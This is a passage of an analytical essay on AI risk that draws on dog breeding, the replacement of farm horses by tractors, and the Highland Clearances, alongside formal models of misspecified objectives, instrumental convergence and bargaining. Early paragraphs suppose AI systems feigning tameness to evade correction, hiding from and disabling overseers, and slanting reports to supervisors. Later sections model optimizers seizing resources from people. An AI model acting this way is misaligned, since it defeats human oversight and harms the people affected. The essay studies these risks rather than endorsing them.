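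Quintin Pope, one of the optimists whom Byrnes answers, thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to be useful for forecasting. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, during which evolution adjusts the genes once. The brain's reward system is not defined in terms of genetic fitness, and evolution does not intervene when a child begins to learn the wrong things. To repeat this, developers would have to build a learner whose reward did not depend on what they wanted, let it do billions of times more learning than they did shaping, and never intervene. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers have little to learn from it.

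Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that explaining one episode in human history doesn't justify dismissing evolution as evidence altogether. That standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. This seems fair as a general point, but it doesn't make evolution evidence about supervision, because evolution never supervised anybody. In Byrnes's version, Ev doesn't supervise anyone either, although she chooses people's rewards with her own goal in mind.

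Dogs are a better example of what an attentive designer can do. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI developers to breeders, who choose the animals' surroundings and the behaviour they reward. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts each of a network's internal numbers instead of relying on chance mutations. Unlike dogs, modern language models can also explain what their developers want, although the essay concedes that a model could understand this without acting on it.

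The dogs show that early correction can make divergence much rarer. They are weaker evidence about the motive to evade correction, because no wolf cub worked out that people were keeping the tame ones and acted tame so that it would be bred. A woman who knew about Ev's inspections could put on an act like that, and so could an AI that understood its own training. Experiments on AI agents facing replacement are more direct evidence about this motive.

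Supervision also has to keep up with the AI. Another commenter under *Sharp left turn discourse* suggested that what matters is "slack", or how far a system can drift between corrections. Byrnes agreed that continuous correction would remove the problem if supervisors always had the same abilities and ways of thinking as the AI, but called that assumption dubious. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out things that nobody predicted, and its supervisors may learn of them only from its reports, which it can frame favourably or unfavourably. Byrnes also expects competition to favour less obedient systems, because they will make more money.

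Suppose that Ev's design would lead 40 people in every 100 to diverge if she left them alone, and that her visits catch and correct 36 of them. The remaining four are the ones she failed to notice, and if they know what happened to the others, each has a reason to stay hidden and to disable her if possible. If each of the original 40 would have done her one unit of harm by ignoring her, the visits leave her worse off only if each of the remaining four does her more than ten.

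That could happen if people would merely have neglected her had she not corrected them. It is much less likely if she owns their land, because uncorrected people would also have had reason to take it, and there would have been ten times as many of them.

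## Horses after the tractor, with a model of shared resources

Ev had land only because the story gave her some. Horses need land for food, and in the twentieth century American farmers found other uses for it. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the number of horses and mules on US farms at a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 and at fewer than 3 million in 1960. Tractors took over their work; according to Southeast AgNet (2026), farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when the census counted about 4.1 million horses and mules.

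A mature farm horse ate the yield of about three acres of cropland a year. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, farm draft animals ate the output of roughly 22% of all cropland harvested between 1880 and 1920, and animals in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. The cropland used to grow their feed peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915 and had shrunk to 5 million by 1960. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

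Horses meet Feinberg's condition for having interests, since a horse that trots to the gate at feeding time wants oats and presumably expects to find them there. They also need feed and pasture that their owners could use for something else. They have little capacity to resist, and owners had reduced it long before the tractor. Stallions are hard to handle, so owners castrated most males, and in 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. Castration was hostile conduct if it went against the horses' interests, and it was routine when horses were most useful.

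Organized opposition to the tractor came from people. The Horse Association of America appealed to the welfare of farmers, not horses, when it blamed the tractor for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Farmers who had once raised their own horses and feed, it argued, now had to buy tractors and fuel.

### How the herd shrank

Most of the decline came from breeding fewer foals. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt. Breeding is profitable when this ratio is above one, but when it is below one, a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy an existing one. By 1925 the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse was less than half its 1915 level, and the proportion of colts in the national herd fell along with the ratio. Breeders had also cut back when prices fell in the 1890s, before there were tractors.

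A small change in breeding can cause a large decline. If five in every hundred horses die each year, five foals per hundred horses keep the herd steady. With two foals per hundred, the herd shrinks by 3% a year and loses about 46% of its animals in twenty years. The actual fall between 1920 and 1940 was 44%, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

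Killing played a larger part later. Csorba lists the number of horses "disappearing" from farms each year alongside the number slaughtered in federally inspected plants, mostly to make dog and cat food. Slaughter came to 6% of disappearances in 1940 and almost 49% in 1956. These percentages are not shares of all deaths, because the number disappearing is the net fall in the herd. If 100 horses die and 60 foals are born, 40 horses have disappeared. If owners had sent 20 of the 100 to slaughter, the table would show 50%, although only a fifth of the deaths were killings.

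According to the table, the plants killed about 3.4 million animals in total from 1940 to 1958, while the herd shrank by about 11.4 million. Slaughter in these plants therefore equalled about 30% of the decline and a smaller share of all deaths. But in the 1950s the herd was shrinking by about 10% a year. A natural death rate of 5% a year could not have caused that, even if no foals were born. Either the remaining animals were unusually old or owners were having many of them killed, and probably both.

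Farmers' affection for their horses slowed the change. Olmstead and Rhode note that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and that tractors helped make this affordable by raising farm output, which lowered the price of feed. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. The number of horses eventually recovered somewhat. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, almost all of them kept for recreation.

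### Whether fewer births are a harm

Sending a healthy horse to be made into dog food is hostile, because it deprives the horse of years it would otherwise have had. Deciding not to breed a foal deprives nobody, just as not conceiving a child deprives nobody. The change in land use was also fairly gentle, since farmers could plant wheat in a field after the horses it used to feed had died.

Some philosophers would still count the foals that were never born as a loss. If total welfare is what matters, having more than 20 million fewer horses at any one time is a large loss, provided that their lives would have been good. That is doubtful for a horse that spent its life hauling coal underground. Other philosophers reject this calculation altogether. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that good lives do not make the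 world better if the individuals living them would otherwise never have existed.

The dispute is about whether the world became worse, which can happen without anyone in it being worse off. Whether horses were harmed is a narrower question. Slaughter harmed the horses that were killed, but much of the decline came from owners breeding fewer foals. This harmed neither the horses alive at the time nor the foals that were never bred, although the owners were not trying to avoid harm.

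That is less reassuring for people, whose prospects Soares has also compared with those of horses. Many people want children and grandchildren, and most expect to depend on someone younger when they are old. An AI system that made births dwindle against people's wishes would harm people already alive, many of them badly. Horses presumably don't make plans for their grandchildren. People who use contraception also choose to do so, whereas a horse's owner decides whether it breeds.

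### A hundred acres

Suppose an owner has 100 acres and plants x of them with crops and y with fodder for horses, so that x + y = 100. Before the tractor, even an owner who cared only about crops would plant some fodder, because horses pulled the plough. The tractor removes that reason, so the amount of fodder the owner plants then depends on how much the owner values the horses for their own sake.

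If the owner gives horses no weight, the value of the farm is simply x, and the best choice is y = 0.

Now suppose the owner cares about horses with a weight w between 0 and 1, and values the farm at

(1 − w)x + wy.

Moving an acre from crops to fodder loses 1 − w and gains w, and these amounts are the same for every acre. When w is below one-half, the loss is bigger than the gain, so the owner plants no fodder, even at a weight of 0.49. When w is above one-half, the owner plants fodder on the whole farm.

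The outcome is different if each additional acre matters less than the one before. Let the value be

(1 − w) ln x + w ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly as its argument grows. An extra acre of crops now adds about (1 − w)/x and an extra acre of fodder about w/y. The owner does best when these are equal, which happens at y = 100w. A weight of one-tenth gives the horses ten acres, enough cropland for three of them at three acres each.

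So whether slight care saves a party depends on the shape of the agent's values and the size of the farm, as well as on the weight. With a weight of 0.01, the owner plants one acre of fodder, which is too little to keep one horse alive. On an estate of 10,000 acres, the same weight leads the owner to plant 100 acres, which feeds 33 horses. A very rich agent might therefore save many others even if it cared very little about them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has estimated that sparing people would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources.

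The logarithm favors the horses, however, because it makes the first scrap of fodder infinitely valuable. A milder version replaces ln x and ln y with ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + y). The owner then plants 102w − 1 acres of fodder, or none if w is below about 0.0098. The owner plants fodder only if the first acre of it is worth more to him than the last acre of crops. Farmers who bought a tractor and kept an old horse or two may have valued horses in roughly this way, although many kept horses because early tractors could not do every job.

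To add resistance to the calculation, suppose horses could make the owner lose k for every acre of fodder ploughed up. An owner with the first, straight-line kind of care would leave the fodder alone if w + k were greater than 1 − w. With a weight of one-tenth, k would have to exceed 0.8, which is eight times what an acre of fodder is worth to the owner and more than the owner would lose from an occasional kick.

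Natural selection, which needs no land, has no line in this budget.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the owner's problem in more general terms. It models a robot and its principal, the person or body the robot is meant to act for. The principal cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Because of physical limits, at some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. The robot gradually changes the world, within the physical limits, until its objective is as high as it can go.

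Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective does mention, and score higher, so the world would not have settled. The result holds for any objective that increases with every attribute it mentions. For example, an owner who valued wheat and barley logarithmically would plant some of each but no fodder.

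Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, and the objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. (These starting values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

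| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score on the objective | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | about 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout the process, but the designer is better off only for the first part. A designer who checked the site midway would have been delighted.

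In this version the loss is modest, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of welfare u, however low, the robot will eventually bring the principal down to u or lower, whichever attributes its objective leaves out, if two conditions hold. The first is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

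The second condition fails for a principal who values crops and fodder equally and linearly, so that an acre of one is always as good as an acre of the other. Such a principal loses nothing when the robot turns fodder into crops. The shape of the farm owner's values determined how much land the horses kept, whereas the robot gives the missing attributes no weight at all, and the shape of the principal's values determines how much that hurts. Anything that has to eat is already badly hurt when its food falls to zero.

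The paper also considers two ways to prevent the loss. If the robot has to keep every missing attribute constant, then any gain on its objective is a gain for the principal, but it is hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the principal can replace the objective at regular intervals with one that includes whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the principal to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the replacement. Horses could not give farmers a new objective, so they depended on what farmers already cared about.

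### Taking from a place the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) also considers an agent that cares slightly about those it affects. The paper is about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek more resources because resources help with most goals. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to cure cancer would both benefit from more electricity. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had already argued for this claim informally.

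In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

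Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, and can act there in ways that recover the resources they use, as a solar panel recovers the energy spent on making it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the region's resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

They then let the agent care a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the people's region can make to the agent's total. Every best plan still takes resources from the region if

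gain elsewhere > Δ.

If ploughing a meadow would add 10 to the value of the rest of the farm, and the fate of the meadow's horses can matter to the owner by at most 2, the owner will use the meadow. If their fate can matter by as much as 15, the theorem does not determine what the owner will do. With the logarithmic values above, planting no fodder is infinitely bad, so Δ is infinite and no gain can exceed it.

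These results show only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it takes enough to hurt anyone. For example, an owner who spread the horses' manure on the wheat would be taking something from the region without hurting the horses.

To reach a stronger conclusion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

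Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's region contains four 0s, and the people's region contains four 1s. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can change all four of its own. Suppose the agent also cares slightly about the people's region, valuing each 1 there at 0.1 and each 1 in its own region at 1. Leaving the people alone is then worth 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and burning all their bits is worth 4, so it still burns them. The agent would spare them only if it valued their 1s more than half as much as its own.

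The agent in this example has linear values, which is why slight care achieves so little. But caring more would create another problem, because an agent that values 1s will also turn any 0s in the people's region into 1s, or burn them, even if the people liked them as they were. Something similar happened to horses in the decades when farmers valued them most. Breeders selected for weight and pulling power, and the average farm horse became heavier and stronger, whether or not that was good for the horse.

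Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer two arguments for optimism. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. They reply that an agent with plenty elsewhere will still take what people have, unless taking it uses more resources than it gains. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than from taking what they have. Similarly, farmers fed horses while their work was worth the feed, and bred fewer of them once a machine could do the work more cheaply.

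Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model has limits. Its agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and is not part of the world it acts on. Other agents are only part of the environment, and the agent can predict their reactions. The model does not show how much difference it would make if people resisted in ways the agent did not expect.

### Useful resources and catastrophic pursuit

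A person might have many uses for money and still refuse to rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Thorstad uses this example to separate three claims. The weakest is that power and resources would help with most goals. A stronger claim is that most intelligent agents will pursue them, and a much stronger one is that most will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks that claim's leading defences fail to establish it.

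One defence is that AI systems will probably have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that goals can be wrong without being dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be willing to sacrifice humanity, a system would have to give people's fate far too little weight, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models interpret goals less literally than the robots in older thought experiments, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

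The other defence is mathematical. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent's rewards are shuffled at random among the possible outcomes, a choice that leaves the agent more options is at least as likely to be the best one as a choice that leaves it fewer. Being switched off leaves no options, so staying on is the better choice under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

Thorstad answers with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If engineers replaced the off state with Dreamland, the theorem would predict that agents tend to go there, because it offers so many options. So either engineers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and counting options is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad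 also doubts that shuffled goals reveal much about real ones. Someone who helps an old lady across the road would rob her if the values of the two acts were swapped, but it is not just luck that they value helping her more.

These are good objections to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting possible goals. They are weaker against the result about missing attributes, which doesn't depend on how likely any goal is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens if an agent gives something no weight and optimizes without limit, whereas Thorstad's reluctant bank robber gives a lot of weight to other people and the rule of law. The disagreement is largely about which of these two agents an advanced AI will resemble, and that can't be determined from either theorem.

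*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one situation allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first, and almost certain to if its range is wider in every direction. Agents will therefore sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power.

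Real choices are rarely so simple, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it give one outcome of its choice a one-half chance, leaving the other three with a one-sixth chance each.

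An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which removes all risk of the disaster, to the second, which leaves a one-sixth chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, because it gives that outcome a one-half chance instead of one-third. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on which kind of agent is choosing.

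The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because that would help with almost any goal. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative about AI systems in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, since engineers will try to choose them.

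Even an agent that seeks power may not need to take any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would all give way if anyone suggested something else. Each has complete power over the toppings without taking any from the others. Tarsney suspects that power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and won't give way, but leaves open exactly when one agent's gain is another's loss. The question is simpler for land, because an acre planted with wheat can't also grow oats for horses, however accommodating the horses are.

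## The Highland Clearances

Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the north of Scotland removed many thousands of tenants, usually to make room for large sheep farms. A valley full of sheep could not also support all the families who had farmed it. The landlords called this "removal". Richards (2007) explains in *Debating the Highland Clearances* that "clearance" became the general term only around 1840, and that people used it as a reproach.

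The most notorious removals took place between about 1807 and 1821 on the estate of the Countess of Sutherland. Her tenants grew some grain in the inland valleys and sold cattle to pay the rent. Most had no lease, so she could lawfully evict them after giving notice. Highland chiefs had once needed their tenants as fighting men. After the government broke the clans' military power in the 1740s, a tenant's value to a landlord depended increasingly on the rent, and sheep farmers could pay far more. On the Strathy estate, in the same county, one sheep farmer paying £400 a year replaced eighteen families who had paid £185 between them. To match his offer, each family would have had to pay about £22 a year instead of about £10.

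Donald MacLeod, a stonemason from Strathnaver who later published his memories of the evictions, dates the start of the policy to 1807, when the estate removed about 90 families from two parishes. It planned to move at least 60 more from Kildonan in 1813. In 1814 it removed about 430 families, perhaps 2,000 people, from Strathnaver and Brora, and larger removals followed between 1818 and 1820. Estimates of the total vary, and the travel site Undiscovered Scotland gives an upper figure of 15,000.

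The estate meant to move these people to the coast, not to get rid of them altogether. Its chief agent, James Loch, set out the plan in an 1820 book, part of which appears in Electric Scotland's *The History of the Highland Clearances*. Loch argued that the mountains suited sheep, but that people who lived there went hungry whenever the crops failed. On the coast, he argued, they could fish for herring and learn regular work, while the hills produced wool for English mills. He wrote that in the famine of 1816–17 Lord Stafford advanced over £3,000 to tenants who had cattle and sent nearly £9,000 worth of meal to those who had none, while the families already on the coast hardly suffered and went on paying their rent.

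Loch was defending his employers, but the spending is hard to explain if they cared only about rent. The resettlement was also badly organized. In the spring of 1814, tenants who had to leave at the end of May still did not know where their coastal plots would be, although each family would have to build its own house there.

### Two accounts of the same fires

Patrick Sellar was one of the estate's two factors, or managers. In December 1813 he won the lease of a new sheep farm in Strathnaver, and so became responsible for evicting people from land he was about to rent himself. The following March his shepherds burned the heather to bring up fresh grass for his flock, which left the outgoing tenants' cattle without grazing just before the tenants had to sell them.

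Sellar's lawyers later maintained that the tenants had agreed to the burning and gained by it. The burning was ordinary good management to a sheep farmer, but a family with thin cattle to sell saw it as an attack on their living. Both descriptions fit even if nobody lit the fire in order to starve the cattle.

There was a similar dispute over the houses. Eviction parties destroyed the roof timbers, sometimes by burning them, so that families could not move back in. Sellar's lawyers said the buildings were already his by then, because the tenants had left. Prosecutors said the timber belonged to the tenants.

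Sellar stood trial at Inverness in April 1816, and Mackenzie's *The History of the Highland Clearances* reprints a report of the proceedings. The gravest charge was culpable homicide. According to the indictment, Sellar had a house set on fire while Margaret McKay, a bedridden woman of about 90, was still inside, although he knew that moving her might kill her. Her daughter carried her out in a scorched blanket, and she died about five days later.

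By the end of the evidence the prosecutor had dropped most of the charges and no longer argued that her death was homicide. Sellar's lawyer told the jury that the case was really a conflict between the law and resistance to it. The judge told them that Sellar had kept some of the barns from the outgoing tenants and that the tenants had lost by it, but that he had acted within his legal rights. The fifteen jurors, eight of whom the report identifies by their estates, acquitted him in a quarter of an hour.

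Contemporaries complained that a jury of gentlemen had not given the Gaelic-speaking witnesses a fair hearing. Later writers have also disagreed. Richards, in *The Mind of Patrick Sellar (1780-1851)*, cites Ian Grimble, who likened Sellar to the Nazi leader Reinhard Heydrich, and Philip Gaskell, who found it incredible that a jury could have reached any other verdict. Richards doubts that anyone will settle the matter.

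Sellar's letters are better evidence of what he thought he was doing. He had once considered Highland sheep farming detestable, but by 1815 he was writing that removal would bring comfort and happiness even to "the very people who oppose it". He stood to make a great deal of money from removal, and people readily believe what suits them, so he may well have believed this, but his belief did not help a family whose barn he had taken.

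The scale of the burning is also uncertain. In Random Scottish History's *Letter 7* (2018), MacLeod describes climbing a hill at about eleven at night and counting 250 houses on fire, many of them his relatives' homes. He places this after Sellar's acquittal, whereas Undiscovered Scotland dates it to 1814. The estate had forbidden fire in evictions after 1816, so either MacLeod misremembered the date or the eviction parties ignored the order. The National Library of Scotland's *1814-20* sensibly notes that MacLeod wrote in anger and long afterwards, but that other sources confirm such things happened.

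Historians disagree about the landlords' motives as well. James Hunter argues that Highland landlords destroyed whole communities to pay for lavish lives. Michael Fry replies that critics have absurdly exaggerated the landlords' guilt, that the Sutherland estate was trying to keep its people by giving them a more secure living, and that the population of the Highlands rose during the Clearances. The population did rise until 1851, but a population can grow while thousands of families lose their farms, so the increase is weak evidence about whether those families suffered. Hunter's explanation fits Sutherland less well than indebted estates, because Lord Stafford was arguably the richest man in Britain and put a large part of his fortune into the county.

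### When tenants refused to go

Loch wrote that the removals arose from "a real regard" for the tenants' "interests and prosperity". This claim is hard to test against the tenants' behaviour, because Loch took quiet departures as a sign that they understood the benefits and blamed resistance on troublemakers who had misled them.

The estate's behaviour is a better test. In February 1813 the people of Kildonan chased off the men who had come to value their land for a sheep farm. The factor wrote that without the power to put down "this banditti" there would be no more improvement. The government sent soldiers from Fort George and Inverness in fishing boats, but the two sides came to terms before the soldiers could act. As Richards recounts in an essay on Highland resistance, the estate agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the factor promised to give proper warning of future removals and to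 avoid harsh methods. The estate also paid generous prices for the people's cattle. The people still had to leave, and many emigrated to Canada.

We would expect prosecutions if the estate had wanted to hurt its tenants, and we would expect it to drop the plan if it had put their wishes first. It may have pressed on because it considered the plan good for them, or simply because it wanted the land. Those two motives would lead to different behaviour in the spring of 1814, when the coastal plots were not ready. An estate chiefly concerned with the tenants' welfare would have waited until they had somewhere to live. Sellar did let some of them stay a little longer, at his colleague's request, but the evictions went ahead in June. By then his own sheep, crowded onto another farm, were dying for lack of food.

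The estate's conduct after the trial supports the same conclusion. It replaced Sellar as factor, later barred him from taking any part in evictions, and forbade burning. It then cleared more people than before. The estate had changed the methods that brought it bad publicity, but it was still evicting people to gain land.

The estate's conduct can fairly be called hostile, since it took land from people who needed it and sent for soldiers when they objected, but the word poorly describes its aim. To predict what the estate would do next, it was more useful to know how valuable a valley was to it and how much trouble the people there could cause.

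Disturbances were fairly common. Richards counts at least forty in the Highlands between 1800 and 1855, and they tended to follow a pattern. The villagers sent away the first officer who brought eviction papers. They might strip the next one naked or burn his papers in front of him. A sheriff then arrived with constables, and women and boys met them with stones while most of the men waited behind. Finally the authorities called for troops, and the news that soldiers were coming usually ended the resistance. A minister often arranged a settlement that delayed the eviction without preventing it.

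At Culrain, on another landlord's estate, six hundred people faced eviction in 1820 with nowhere to go. A crowd drove back a sheriff with forty constables and armed militia. One woman was shot, probably fatally. The people resisted for a fortnight before giving in.

Tenants who submitted were not always treated more gently. According to MacLeod's *Gloomy Memories* (reprinted in 1987), the tenants of 1814 did not resist and expected the estate at least to let them keep their houses while they moved their belongings and looked after their crops. Instead, eviction parties began pulling down and burning the houses soon after the May term day.

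### What the weaker side can get

Resistance in Kildonan brought both soldiers and concessions. Fearon's (1995) model of bargaining between states, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why the two go together. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

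More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1. The stronger side wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs it c, measured as a share of the stake. A fight is then worth p − c to the stronger side, which will reject any settlement that gives it less. The most that the weaker side can obtain is therefore

1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c.

If p is 0.9 and c is 0.05, the weaker side can get up to 15% of the stake. If p is 0.9999 and c is 0.001, it can get only about 0.1%.

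These figures are upper limits, because the weaker side would also suffer losses in a fight and will accept anything better than what it expects from fighting. In the first example, if the weaker side's losses would also be 0.05, a fight is worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to it. A stronger side that bargains well can reach a settlement by giving it little more than that.

Tenants with stones had almost no chance of defeating the British army, so p was close to 1 and their bargaining power came almost entirely from c. The Kildonan people sent petitions and a deputation to London, and newspapers there took up their case. Richards reports that the landlord most feared a discussion in the House of Commons. The stones helped mainly by drawing newspaper coverage. A landlord who disliked hurting people would also have had a higher c, so even slight sympathy could gain the tenants something, as it did for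 the horses in some versions of the hundred-acre farm.

Because c is a share of the stake, it falls as the stake becomes more valuable. If an eviction causes £50 worth of trouble, c is 0.05 for a valley worth £1,000 and 0.025 for one worth £2,000. So when sheep farmers offered higher rents, tenants who resisted just as fiercely could expect smaller concessions relative to the land's value.

The model also explains why people fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Lady Stafford and her advisers were astonished by the anger in Kildonan. A petition would not have revealed it so clearly, because people who intend to give way can also sign one. Facing armed men is more convincing because it is dangerous. The factor feared that giving way in Kildonan would encourage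 resistance across the Highlands, so he had a reason to call for troops even if the valley itself was not worth the expense.

Tenants could also refuse to cooperate, a source of power that Fearon's division of a fixed stake leaves out. Sutherland's plan needed people who would fish, build and take up new trades, and soldiers could not make them do it well. Richards argues that sullen refusal to cooperate damaged such plans more than rioting did, and that most of the investment came to nothing. This power mattered where the landlord still needed the people for something, but it gave no protection against a landlord who wanted only sheep. Horses had similar protection until the tractor arrived.

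### Promises by the stronger side

The terms agreed in Kildonan included a promise about future evictions. Fearon's model shows why such a promise may be worth little when one side is growing stronger.

Suppose two sides would have an even chance in a fight today, but from next year one of them would win nine times in ten. The use of all the land is worth 1 a year, and each side values each year's use at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. The winner keeps the land forever, and each side loses 0.5 by fighting.

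A fight today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each side, so both would prefer a permanent even split, which is worth 5 to each. But next year a fight would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 to the side that has grown stronger, which would then have reason to demand more than half. The weaker side could get no more than a fight would bring it, 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. Even if it had all the land this year, giving way next year would leave it with a total of only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. It therefore does better to fight now for 4.5, although both sides would gain from an even split that could be enforced.

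Fearon argues that this kind of war happens because no third party can guarantee the bargain. It can happen even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The same difficulty can arise when the thing in dispute seems impossible to divide, such as a valley that a sheep farmer wants whole. One side can usually compensate the other with money or land elsewhere, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible stakes are really problems of commitment.

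Highland tenants were too weak to start a war before their position got worse, but they had the same trouble enforcing promises. Once the Kildonan people had dispersed to the coast and to Canada, they could no longer gather in the valley to hold the factor to his word. MacLeod describes a more one-sided bargain after the trial. The factors persuaded or frightened householders into signing a promise to leave. The householders kept their promise, he says, but the factors never delivered what they had promised in return and burned the houses about a month later.

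Yet MacLeod also mentions that tenants who still held leases were left alone until the leases ran out, except for some whom the factors had talked or frightened into giving them up. These tenants were neighbours of the people whose houses burned and dealt with the same factors, but a court would enforce their leases. Anyone proposing bargains between people and AI systems has to find a comparable means of enforcement.

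### From Skye to the Crofters Act

In 1882 a landlord on the island of Skye tried to evict people from the Braes district after a dispute over lost grazing rights. The crofters, or small tenants, burned the first summons. Police came from Glasgow to make arrests, and a crowd in which women were prominent fought them. Richards points out that almost every detail had precedents from earlier in the century, including the burnt papers and the outside police.

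This time the protests spread and the government responded. In 1883 it set up a Royal Commission under Lord Napier, which travelled round the Highlands and Islands and took evidence from ordinary people about the evictions. The commissioners distrusted much of what they heard, because many witnesses were repeating hearsay or stories from childhood, but they concluded that written records and traces of abandoned settlements supported the general account.

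The Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act of 1886 gave crofters security of tenure as long as they paid the rent and met certain other conditions, and it set up a commission that could fix fair rents. In Fearon's terms, the Act supplied the missing third party, so a landlord's promise not to evict no longer depended on how much trouble the tenants could make that year. But it came too late for Strathnaver, and it did not generally return cleared land to the families who had lost it.

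Since the crofters' methods had hardly changed, Richards looks for the explanation outside the Highlands. Newspapers covered the protests closely, unrest in Ireland had made politicians nervous about land, and middle-class opinion in the south had become more sympathetic. Parliament also extended the vote to many crofters in 1884. The crofters were no more likely than their grandparents to defeat an army, but a government that used one against them now risked far more political damage.

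Earlier resistance contributed to this, though how much is hard to say. Most of those who threw stones before 1882 only delayed their clearance, but resistance had stopped a few clearances, including one at Coigach in the 1850s, and left a published record of grievances.

The trouble that evictions caused landlords depended on much that they had in common with their tenants. They belonged to the same species, and readers in London could easily imagine being old, ill and evicted. They were mostly Protestants, so a minister could denounce the landlord, as the minister at Culrain did, and still persuade the people to accept his terms. They also lived under the same law. It heavily favoured landlords, but Sellar was still tried under it, and crofters eventually gained security of tenure. The Clearances cannot show how people would fare against a stronger party with which they shared none of this.

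Landlords also needed other people to carry out their evictions. In 1813 the Home Secretary learned that most of the militiamen near Kildonan either faced removal themselves or sympathized with those who did, so the soldiers had to come from elsewhere.

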